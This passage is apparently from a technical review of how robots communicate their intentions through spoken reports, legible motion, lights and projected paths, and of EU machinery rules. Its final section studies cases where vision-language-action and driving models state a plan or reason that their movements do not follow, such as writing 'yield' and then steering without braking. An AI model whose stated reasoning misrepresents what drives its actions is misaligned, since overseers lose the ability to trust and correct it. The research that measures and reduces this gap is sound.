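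The best order depends on what the listener wants to know. The informative order has an advantage in this test because participants had to identify the robot's goal, and this order prioritizes actions that distinguish one goal from another. An owner who has just told her robot to clear the table already knows the goal. A person in the corridor may care more about where the robot will go in the next few seconds, so "Go to the central corridor" is the most useful statement for them, although it reveals little about the goal.

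The method also relies on the robot's estimate of what the user believes. Persiani and Hellström assume that users know exactly how the robot plans. If a home robot wrongly assumes its owner knows that it treats vases as dishes, it will give "I'll take the vase" a low score and may leave out the one decision she would want to correct. The estimate is also harder to compute with a language model that writes a single plan than with a planner like theirs, which can generate alternative plans and rate them by cost.

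### Reports from a robot in another room

Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, tested what happens when a robot reports its state throughout a task. Thirty adults each asked for a household item, such as water or fruit. Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with an arm, went to another room to fetch it while the participant waited with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest.

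Each person tried two versions in random order. In the hidden-execution version, the system reported no intermediate steps and handled failures itself, telling the user only if the whole task failed. In the reporting version, Pepper announced each change of state and showed progress on its tablet. Stretch had seven states: idle, navigating, searching, grasping, failed, recovering and delivering. The researchers chose these instead of raw sensor data so that people could understand the updates without knowing how the robot worked.

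| Measure (average) | Hidden execution | Continuous reports | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's working time that people spent attending to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% | < 0.001 |
| Understanding of what the robot was doing (self-rated, 1 to 5) | 3.12 | 4.31 | < 0.001 |
| Dependability and sense of control (1 to 5) | 3.36 | 4.18 | < 0.001 |
| Time to make the request | 33.5 s | 49.9 s | < 0.001 |
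| Time for the robot to carry it out | 162.6 s | 137.3 s | 0.016 |
| Total time | 196.1 s | 187.3 s | 0.271 |
| Success rate | 86.7% | 90.0% | 0.754 |

People also found the reporting version more engaging and enjoyable, and 83% preferred it. Only 10% preferred hidden execution.

The reports probably didn't make the robot faster. Its working time was shorter with reports, but Zhao and colleagues suggest this was because it needed fewer attempts to grasp an object (1.8, compared with 2.2 in hidden execution), a difference that could be chance. Making the request took 16 seconds longer with reports because of the extra conversation, so the reporting version might be slower overall if grasping were equally successful in both versions.

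The higher ratings are also hard to attribute to the reports alone. When something went wrong in the reporting version, Pepper asked the user whether to try again, whereas in hidden execution it tried again without asking. People may have felt more in control because they had a decision to make. Zhao and colleagues credit Pepper's physical presence too, but they didn't test the same updates on a phone.

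Participants rated their own understanding of the robot, but the researchers didn't test it by asking them to name the robot's current state or predict its next one. Participants also waited for a single object in a short laboratory session, and people who welcome such reports at first may find them irritating after many repetitions.

People attended to the task for roughly 26 seconds of the robot's working time when execution was hidden, and for about 116 seconds when the robot gave reports. Zhao and colleagues treat the increase as a sign of engagement. The extra attention suits someone who wants to supervise, but it takes another minute and a half from someone who sent the robot so that she could get on with her own work. The study didn't measure workload, so it can't show whether people experienced this as a burden.

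### Actions, reasons and expected outcomes

Pepper's updates told people what Stretch was doing, but people can't tell from a label such as "searching" why the robot is looking in that room or whether it is likely to find anything. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a fuller list of what a person needs to know about a robot or a software assistant. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The examples here are for the table-clearing robot.

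| Level | What the person learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current action | The machine's goal, what it is doing and how far it has got | "I'm carrying the glass to the kitchen." |
| Reasons | Why it chose this, including the limits it took into account | "I took the glass first because it was close to the edge of the table." |
| Projected outcome and uncertainty | What it expects to happen, and how likely this is | "I should finish in four minutes, unless the kitchen door is shut." |

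The last example also identifies something that could stop the robot. The model has no separate level for who is in control, so a designer could follow it exactly and still leave out that a remote expert was moving the arm.

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants managed a team of unmanned vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, a software assistant recommended one plan and offered a backup, and the participant chose between them. One display gave basic information about the plans, another added the assistant's reasons, and a third also showed projected outcomes and uncertainty. Each participant completed eight missions with each display. In three of every eight, the recommended plan was wrong because the assistant had not accounted for some information, such as a change in what the commander wanted.

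Participants made better choices as the display showed more information. They trusted the assistant more but also became better at rejecting its bad recommendations, so the added trust wasn't simply misplaced. Neither their workload nor their response time increased. Mercado and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research, in which people became more accurate but had more work and responded more slowly.

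In 2022, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 controlled experiments on transparency. They found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored a machine. Results also varied with the task and with how well designers had integrated the extra information into the existing display. The review did not pool the results, so it does not estimate the size of the effect.

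Most of this evidence comes from people at a workstation whose job was to look at the screen. The owner of a home robot is in a similar position when she approves a plan before the robot starts. Once the robot is working and she is cooking or on the phone, she is more like someone who only monitors, and the evidence is weakest for people in that role.

### When more information makes things worse

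The average results don't support a general claim that more information overloads people. Some experiments have found that particular additions did harm, however, and critics of transparency object that every extra fact takes attention from the others.

In an experiment that Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues reported in 2016, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated area while watching for threats and communicating with their commanders. A software assistant suggested route changes, and about a third of its suggestions were wrong. One group saw no reasons for the suggestions, another saw reasons, and a third saw reasons with further detail about the information behind them. Participants who saw only the reasons made better decisions than those who saw none, and were less likely to accept bad advice. Those who also saw the further detail made worse decisions than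 the reasons-only group and accepted more bad advice.

The short reasons gave people something to check against what they knew, but the further detail may have been harder to interpret. Busy people who can't interpret a reason may accept the suggestion that comes with it without checking it.

People can also rely on a system's stated reasons instead of checking its advice. In an experiment by Shayne Loft and colleagues, published in 2023, participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect adviser. They could check its advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. When the adviser was more transparent, people checked less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload didn't change. Checking less is a saving if the displayed information does the same job as the calculator, but if the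 display contains a mistake, people who don't check lose their chance to catch it.

These findings support short reports that an owner can check. If the robot says "I'm leaving the vase because it has flowers in it", she can notice if it has misjudged the vase. She can't check "I'm 87% confident in my plan" against what she sees in the room. The number would help only if she knew how often the robot was right when it gave such a figure, and what she should do in response.

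Timing probably matters as much as content. A home robot could show routine progress on a screen and speak only when its owner has to act or when it has departed from something she is relying on. Speech reaches her when she isn't looking at the screen, but it interrupts her and she can't go back to it later. Text stays available, but she has to go and read it. Zhao and colleagues compared full reporting only with almost none, and they list reporting failures alone among the options that still need testing.

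If a robot speaks only about problems, its silence may mean that all is well or that its connection has failed. If the screen shows "carrying the glass to the kitchen" with no time beside it, the owner can't tell whether the report is current or ten minutes old. Showing the time of the last update would make this clear and take up little space.

### What EU law requires

Manufacturers who sell machinery in the European Union will soon have a legal duty to make some machines communicate their plans to operators. The duty appears in point 1.1.6(g) of the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to tell operators about its plans in a way they can understand, including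 "what it is going to do and why". The machine must also respond to people appropriately, for instance through words, gestures or movement.

In terms of Chen's model, this requirement covers actions and reasons but doesn't mention uncertainty. It belongs to a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, which also includes avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A manufacturer therefore can't safely assume that a constant stream of messages is the best way to comply.

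The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". The term presumably covers a robot that keeps learning after it is sold. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot whose vision-language-action model learned its behaviour in the factory and never changes afterwards, although the owner would need to know that robot's plans just as much.

Section 1.2.5 requires the selected mode to override every other mode except the emergency stop. If a machine has several modes that need different protective measures or working procedures, it must have a selector that can be locked in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. A manufacturer may replace the selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator, such as a code for maintenance staff.

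This section of Annex III covers modes that people choose. It does not explicitly require machines to announce indirect mode changes, the kind that misled the officers of the Royal Majesty. Other parts of the annex help a little by requiring machines to have whatever indicators safe operation needs, readable from the control position. When one control can perform several actions, the machine must clearly display which one it will perform and, where necessary, require confirmation. That rule would seem to cover a resume button that sometimes restarts the robot's software and sometimes calls a remote driver.

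The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, and under Articles 2 and 3 of the amendment the European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on the amendment still gives 20 January 2027 as the starting date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full, although harmonised standards for AI under the machinery rules are not yet available.

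Some home robots may fall outside these rules. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, if they are covered by the EU's separate laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. It doesn't define "household appliance", so it's unclear whether the exemption covers a humanoid that loads the dishwasher. It doesn't cover robots in warehouses or restaurants.

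Even where the duty applies, it only requires informing operators, whom Annex III defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A guest who meets the robot in the hallway is not an operator. If the robot comes close enough to endanger her, she becomes an "exposed person" and other rules protect her from injury, but point 1.1.6(g) doesn't require the robot to tell her where it is going.

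## Showing intent through motion, light and projected paths

A guest who meets the robot in the hallway may hear no report and has no app to check, but she can watch what it does. People regularly read each other's intent from movement, as when a diner sees a hand move towards the salt and usually knows its target before it arrives. Roboticists have tried to make robots as easy to read by changing how they move and by adding lights, sounds and pictures of the path ahead.

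### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Suppose a robot is reaching for a glass that stands beside a plate. The predictable movement is straight to the glass, but for much of the way it looks almost the same as a reach for the plate. If the hand swings out to the side away from the plate, an observer can tell the goal sooner, although someone who already knew the goal would not expect the detour.

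Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, expressed this as a formula. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, and that they judge each possible goal by how efficient the movement so far would be as a way of reaching it. The probability that an observer gives to a goal G is:

P(G | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

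- S is where the hand started, Q is where it is now, and ξ_S→Q is the path between them.
- C is the cost of a path as the observer sees it, for example its length.
- V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the same from the start.
- P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved.
- Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The legibility score averages the probability of the actual goal, G*, over the whole movement:

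legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ(t) is the hand's position at time t, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. For a movement lasting T seconds, f(t) can be T − t. The predictability score is exp(−C[ξ]), so the path with the lowest C[ξ] is the most predictable.

### A reach for one of two objects

Suppose the objects are 40 centimetres in front of the hand, with the plate 10 centimetres left of centre and the glass 10 centimetres right of it. At first, the observer thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either. Each path carries a penalty equal to its length divided by 5 centimetres. A smaller divisor would represent an observer who is surer that the robot takes short paths.

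The hand starts equally far from both objects, so most of the formula cancels out:

P(glass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_plate − d_glass) / 5))

The two d's are the hand's current distances from the objects, in centimetres. One path runs straight to the glass. The other bends to the right, putting the hand 10, 15 and 15 centimetres right of centre at 10, 20 and 30 centimetres forward, respectively.

| Time elapsed | Direct path: distance to glass, plate | P(glass) | Bent path: distance to glass, plate | P(glass) |
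|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2, 41.2 | 0.50 | 41.2, 41.2 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 30.9, 32.5 | 0.58 | 30.0, 36.1 | 0.77 |
| Half | 20.6, 25.0 | 0.71 | 20.6, 32.0 | 0.91 |
| Three quarters | 10.3, 20.2 | 0.88 | 11.2, 26.9 | 0.96 |

For example, after a quarter of the time on the bent path, the hand is 6.1 centimetres closer to the glass than to the plate. Dividing by 5 gives 1.22, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.22)) is 0.77. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four moments, the legibility score is 0.60 for the direct path and 0.71 for the bent path. The bent path is 13% longer, and its predictability score is about 35% of the direct path's.

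Dragan and Srinivasa's examples use squared speed as the cost instead of length. Their software starts with the predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. This produces exaggerated movements, which animators have long used to make actions clear, even though nobody programs the software to exaggerate.

### Do people read the motion as intended?

To test the distinction, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. They averaged 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the predictable one, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. Others imagined the path in advance and rated how well the video matched it, giving the predictable path 0.8 points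 more on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically reliable but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

HERB's "predictable" path was no more predictable than its legible one. The researchers then asked five other people how they would expect HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, and observers may not agree on that for an unfamiliar robot.

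Exaggeration also has a limit. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa let the dot's path become less and less efficient. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither object. The formula can't predict this reaction, because it treats only the two objects as possible goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be.

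People usually read a robot's motion so they can respond to it, which a video doesn't test. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without collisions but may twist about on the way.

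When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. The type of motion made no difference when the cups were well apart. Even with the cups close together, people did not finish the order significantly faster with legible motion. Some who had identified the cup early kept looking back at the robot to make sure. The experiment gave every movement the same duration, but in a kitchen the longer legible path might take more time.

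Functional motion did much worse than the other two, but the experimenters had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths. Some participants still attributed intentions to the robot, saying it was searching or had "tricked" them.

Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion, and participants tended to say it was also the one they had expected. But when 16 other people watched videos without having to work out the goal, about 70% chose the predictable motion as closer to what they had expected. People who call a robot "predictable" in a questionnaire may therefore mean only that it was easy to work with.

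### Where legible motion fails

A robot has little room to exaggerate its motion on a crowded table. If three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a bend in either direction suggests a neighbouring object. Exaggeration can also bring the robot closer to obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than the predictable one does, to show which of two goals the robot is heading for. On the dining table, a hand that bends away from the plate might come uncomfortably close to the vase.

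The formula also leaves out the observer's position. A guest facing the robot can easily see the hand swing 10 centimetres to the side. Someone watching from the end of the table sees it come slightly nearer, which is harder to judge, and the owner upstairs sees nothing. Some earlier planners kept the robot's movements where people could see them, which helps with blocked views, but a visible movement can still be ambiguous.

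A more basic problem is that the goal in the formula is only the end of the current movement. A perfectly legible reach shows the owner that the robot is taking the glass, but not whether the glass is going to the dishwasher or the bin, or whether a plate comes next. A designer could put these later outcomes into the formula as goals, but the reach for the glass would be nearly the same in each case, so there would be little difference to exaggerate. The shape of a path also can't express a condition such as "unless the kitchen door is shut", and a robot standing still has no motion to read.

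### Legible motion from learned policies

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner calculates a whole path from a cost function, but a learned policy imitates demonstrations, so it needs another way to become legible. Recent work uses diffusion policies, which start with random movements and refine them step by step into usable ones. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a policy that lets a designer adjust the robot's motion gradually from ambiguous to legible. In block-reaching tests, its most legible setting performed about as well as an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, and always reached the block.

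*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) addresses when a robot should exaggerate its motion. The method leaves a trained policy unchanged and adds two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible style if another object lies inside an ellipse drawn around the area where confusion is likely. Otherwise, it takes the efficient path.

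The table gives average results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. "Separation" measures how far the hand stays from the wrong block, with more weight on early moments. Both scores are relative to the range in the demonstrations, and higher is better.

| Policy | Ambiguous scene: separation | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: separation | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
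| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style-conditioned policy | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser keeps furthest from the wrong block but takes long detours even when the goal is obvious. The style-conditioned policy stays somewhat closer to the wrong block and detours only in ambiguous scenes. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues reimplemented Legibility Diffuser because its official code was not available, so the comparison depends partly on their settings. They also ran their policy on a real arm but haven't yet tested it with observers. Keeping the robot's hand well away from the wrong block may not help people recognise its goal sooner.

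ExpressMM, the wheeled robot whose planner rewrites its list of actions after every new instruction, is designed to show more than which object it is reaching for. The planner chooses actions such as "present", "wait" or "retreat" and gives each one a style, such as how intense a gesture is or which way the robot faces. The robot's VLA turns the styled actions into movement. In a classroom demonstration, the robot held tools for a researcher, nodded, and showed confusion when a request was unclear. Twenty-three students watched and filled in a questionnaire.

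On a five-point scale, the students' median answer was 4 for "I could easily interpret the robot's intentions" and 3 for whether the robot's non-verbal behaviours made the interaction more natural. The students never saw the robot without the expressive behaviour, so their answers don't show what it contributed. Nobody asked them to predict the robot's next action.

The claim that the students found the robot predictable is weaker still. Two of the statements were negative. One was that they would not trust the robot to hold objects safely, and the other was that it did not behave predictably. Both had a median score of 4. Pashangpour and colleagues interpret the first 4 as distrust but the second as a sign that the robot was predictable. If a 4 means agreement in both cases, the typical student found the robot unpredictable.

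Whole-body movement can also express a state instead of a goal. Pashangpour and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-4 chose a four-legged robot's posture and speed to match states that people had proposed. Online viewers identified the states better from these movements than from random ones, and about as well as from movements that people had chosen.

### Lights, sounds and status signs

A light works when the robot is standing still, and people can see it from most of the room. Baraka and Veloso used lights on CoBot, the Carnegie Mellon service robot, to show several of its states, and people became more willing to help it. Szafir and colleagues fitted a ring of lights to a drone, which helped people infer more quickly where it was about to fly. But people have to know what a light means. They can understand a flashing light on one side of a robot because they know car indicators,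 but a guest has nothing similar to help them interpret a purple glow.

Sound can reach people who are looking elsewhere. *I'm Not in the Mode to Help* (2020) describes developing and testing multimodal signals, which combine several senses, to show a robot's level of autonomy to someone busy with a demanding task, who has little attention to spare for any signal. A light is also needed for people who enter the room after a tone has sounded. Announcing the level may still not be enough. The Birmingham operators heard every switch announced, but never the reasons for it, and they still came into conflict with the software.

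Researchers have tested status lights more thoroughly on automated cars, where a pedestrian needs to know whether the software or the person inside is driving. In *Effects of Mode Distinction, User Visibility, and Vehicle Appearance on Mode Confusion*, Colley, Hummler and Rukzio showed 59 people 12 videos of an automated car slowing to a halt while a display on the car read "STOPPING". In some videos, viewers could see the passenger make a hand gesture, intended for a headset, that looked like a warning not to cross. The videos varied in whether a turquoise light showed that the car was driving itself, whether a darkened windscreen hid the passenger, and whether the car looked ordinary, futuristic, or ordinary with a conspicuous sensor.

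The light and the sensor both reduced confusion and made people more willing to cross. The futuristic shape made the car seem more automated but did not significantly change people's willingness to cross. The darkened windscreen removed the misleading gesture but confused people, perhaps because they wondered who was behind it.

These results probably overstate the light's benefit, because the experimenters explained what the light meant beforehand. The car also stopped in every video, so being more willing to cross was always the better response. A pedestrian who trusts the light might step out in front of an automated car that hasn't detected them, a risk the experiment could not measure. Similarly, a guest who sees a light showing that software is controlling a home robot can't tell from it whether the robot has detected her.

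### Projected paths and augmented reality

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real room. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, used it to show people wearing headsets where a nearby drone was going. They tested three designs:

- **NavPoints** drew the route as lines between spheres. Timers showed when the drone would reach and leave each sphere, and small moving dots showed its speed.
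- **Arrow** sent an arrow ahead of the drone along its future path, leaving a line behind it.
- **Gaze** turned the drone into a giant eyeball that looked at its next destination.

People worked best with NavPoints and liked it most, according to VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*. One participant could tell from the eyeball which way the drone would go but found the eyeball very unnerving. The team had already dropped two designs in pilot tests because virtual walls around the route cluttered the view and a path on the floor didn't show the drone's height. The height problem wouldn't apply to a robot on wheels.

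Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movements would hit blocks on a table. When a headset displayed the planned movement, people were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time than with the next best method. This is strong evidence about judging a path, but the participants had nothing else to do, and an owner cooking dinner wouldn't study each movement so carefully.

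A headset can work better than a tablet because the wearer doesn't have to look back and forth between the screen and the robot. In another experiment by Szafir's group, people who had to look back and forth while piloting a drone crashed it more often. But few people will wear a headset at home while a robot clears the table. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a phone app that shows a robot's destination, its route, or a moving copy of the robot surrounded by a zone where collisions could occur. The user has to hold up the phone, and a guest without the app sees nothing. A projector on the robot avoids both problems. Shrestha and colleagues projected a red arrow on the floor to show where a mobile robot was heading, which made the robot more legible and people more comfortable.

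All these displays need a path to draw. Software that plans a drive to the kitchen can supply the whole route, but a VLA can supply only its next short chunk of movement. The planner may also replace a plan already on display, so a line on the floor should change as soon as the plan does.

### Which questions each channel can answer

| Channel | What is the robot doing? | What is it committed to next? | What would change that? | Who is in control? |
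|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legible motion | Shows what it is reaching for | Shows nothing beyond the current movement | Cannot show | Cannot show |
| Lights and sounds | Show one of a few states, to people who know the code | Can signal a turn or a stop | Can show that it is waiting, but rarely for what | Can show, if the signal follows whoever commands the motors |
| Projected or augmented-reality path | Shows the current movement | Shows the route as far as the software has planned it | Can mark areas where someone might get in its way | Can show only with an added label |

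None of the three channels says much about what would change the robot's plans. Spoken or written reports express such conditions more easily.

A light is more useful than motion or a projected path for the owner on the stairs, whose robot has stopped in the hallway with a plate. Four colours could show whether the robot has stopped for a person, is planning, is blocked or is under remote control. She would have to remember what each colour means, and if the light showed "blocked", the robot would still have to tell her in words that the kitchen door was the problem.

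## Whether the robot's account matches what it does

Suppose the robot in the hallway tells its owner that it has stopped because the kitchen door is shut. She opens the door, but the robot stays where it is. The explanation was clear and she could act on it, but the door had nothing to do with the stop. The explanation lacked faithfulness, which is the degree to which a robot's stated reasoning or plan reflects what determines its actions.

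### Status from a program and text from a model

Whether a robot's account can differ from what it does depends on how the account is produced. A conventional controller might store "waiting for door" as a value and use that same value to keep the motors stopped. A screen that displays the value can't be wrong about why the program is waiting. The same is true of a symbolic planner, which works through an explicit list of steps, because the screen shows the step the software is executing.

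Such a status can still be wrong about the world, for example if the door sensor is dirty. The Royal Majesty's receiver correctly displayed the position that the autopilot was using, but the ship was miles away from it. A status can also be out of date, or have a label that people misread, like HOLD on Asiana 214. It also describes only the program that stores it, so if the safety layer halts the motors, the planner's status may still be "carrying the glass".

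Many vision-language-action models now write a few lines of text before they move, such as a plan and the next step. Researchers call this embodied chain-of-thought reasoning. On a screen it looks like a controller's status, but it is one more output of a trained model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained such a model to reduce the sum of two errors:

training error = 0.5 × text error + 0.5 × action error

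The text error falls when the model writes the same plans as the training examples, and the action error falls when it makes the same movements. Neither error measures whether the model's movement matches its own plan. The model receives its plan as an input when it chooses a movement, but in the training examples the camera image often indicates the right movement too, so the model can learn to rely mostly on the image. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the text correctly names a tin of soup as the next object, but the arm grasps the cream cheese.

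### Functional and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot selects its actions. They studied self-driving car models that write an explanation and then output a path for the next few seconds.

The researchers tested two versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model. Both had learned from annotated demonstrations, but one had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. For 200 scenes, an annotator compared the two versions' explanations and judged whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to an expert driver's.

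If the explanations guided the driving, better paths should mostly have come with better explanations, but the link was weak. Reinforcement learning improved the car's sideways position most reliably where it had also improved the explanation. However, the position also improved where both versions' explanations were wrong about the scene, and where the annotator preferred the older version's explanation. This doesn't prove that the text had no influence, because the 200 scenes fell into several groups, some of them small, and a model can keep the same explanation while getting better at carrying it out.

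A more direct test is to change the text and watch the movement. If someone replaces "keep to the lane" with "turn right" and the car still drives straight, the text does not control the path. Foutter and colleagues base their strict definition of faithfulness on this kind of intervention, but consider it generally impractical as a training target.

### How much the text changes the movement

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, used a simpler intervention, which was to cut the reasoning short. Their robot arm's model writes out its task, plan, current subtask, next move and visible objects before each action. They made it act after only the first i steps of this text, and compared that action, A_i, with the action A that it chose after all the steps:

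AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

The bars mean the sum of the differences between the two actions, ignoring signs. Suppose the full reasoning moves the hand 4 centimetres forward and 1 to the left, and the shortened reasoning moves it 4 forward and 2 to the right. The score is 0 + 3 = 3. A score of zero means the missing text made no difference to the action, so Duan and colleagues count a higher score as more faithful.

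The score was notably low when they left out all the intermediate reasoning, meaning the arm moved much as it would have with the full text. They suggest this is because they started from a policy that had learned to act without reasoning. A high score shows that the missing text changed the movement, but not that the movement then fitted the words. A low score is harmless when only one movement makes sense.

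Designers can also make a robot faster by loosening the connection between its text and its movement. Writing the full text before every action took about 5 seconds per step. *Fast ECoT* cut this to 2.2 seconds by reusing text from the previous step. An asynchronous version, which acts immediately and updates its text in the background, took 0.7 seconds.

The asynchronous version was generally less faithful, probably because its text lagged behind its movements. But it succeeded more often than the original method, in 77.5% of simulated trials compared with 70.3%, and in 70% of trials on a real arm compared with 64%. The version that waited for its text did best in simulation, at 80%, and stayed about as faithful as the original for most reasoning steps, but it did no better than the original on the real arm. A designer who considered only speed and success on the real arm would therefore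 choose the asynchronous version, even though its text explains its movements least.

### Training the text and the path to agree

Foutter and colleagues tried to make a driving model more faithful by rewarding agreement between the parts of its output. They checked five links:

1. The description of the scene fits the camera image.
2. The explanation follows from the description.
3. The chosen manoeuvre, such as "yield", follows from the explanation.
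4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path also carries out the explanation.

They collected 40,000 examples, added contradictions to some of them, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. They then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to give the same labels. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent links, was 87%.

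Pinocchio then served as a critic during reinforcement learning. The driving model was rewarded both for a path close to the expert's and for text and movements that Pinocchio rated as consistent with each other. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, a country the model had not trained on.

| Reward after learning from demonstrations | Path error (lower is better) | Consistent overall | Description fits the image | Path fits the explanation |
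|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Adding Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points over rewarding the path alone, but path error rose by about 4%. Rewarding agreement with expert reasoning kept descriptions truer to the image, which is one of the links that Pinocchio judges least accurately. Rewarding text that helped to predict the right answer left overall consistency at 25%, slightly lower than before, so text can earn a reward for being useful without becoming more consistent.

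Even the best model's path contradicted its explanation in 29% of scenes. Part of the gain may also come from the driving model learning Gemini's particular mistakes, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the finished models.

Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model could work out its path from the image alone, then write a matching explanation and pass all five checks. The checks can expose an unfaithful explanation but can't confirm that an explanation is faithful.

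The researchers expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, so they used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. In one scene, the model rewarded only for its path wrote that it should slow down, but sped up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but steered without braking. The Pinocchio-trained model described the hazard and braked.

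Across all scenes, the Pinocchio-trained model both recognised the hazard in its text and responded to it for that reason 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but that is five scenes against three. The Pinocchio-trained model's path was appropriate in 31.8% of scenes (21). So in about 16 scenes the car responded appropriately but its text didn't give the hazard as the reason, and someone reading the text would not have known that the car had reacted to anything.

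### Checking the outcome before the robot moves

Wu and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a slightly different sense. Their embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap is the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the movements that follow it. On familiar tasks, one of their models always wrote a correct plan, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry it out. They therefore left the model as it was and added a check, called SEAL, which runs before each subtask:

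1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It proposes ten different sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator works out where each sequence would leave the robot and the objects.
4. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, compares pictures of each outcome with the written step and answers yes or no.
5. The robot executes the first sequence to get a yes.

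They tested SEAL in LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks that DTU-Bench also uses. The table shows success rates for a model trained on their largest dataset, with 50 trials per task.

| Test | Model alone | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described in other words | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or exchanged | 91% | 98% |
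| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 38% | 53% |

The check can only choose among the movements the model proposes. If each proposal independently has a 30% chance of being right, ten proposals will include a right one 97% of the time. If the chance is 2%, they will include one only 18% of the time. This probably explains why SEAL didn't help with new combinations of skills when the model was trained on the smallest dataset. That model succeeded 18% of the time alone and 16% with the check.

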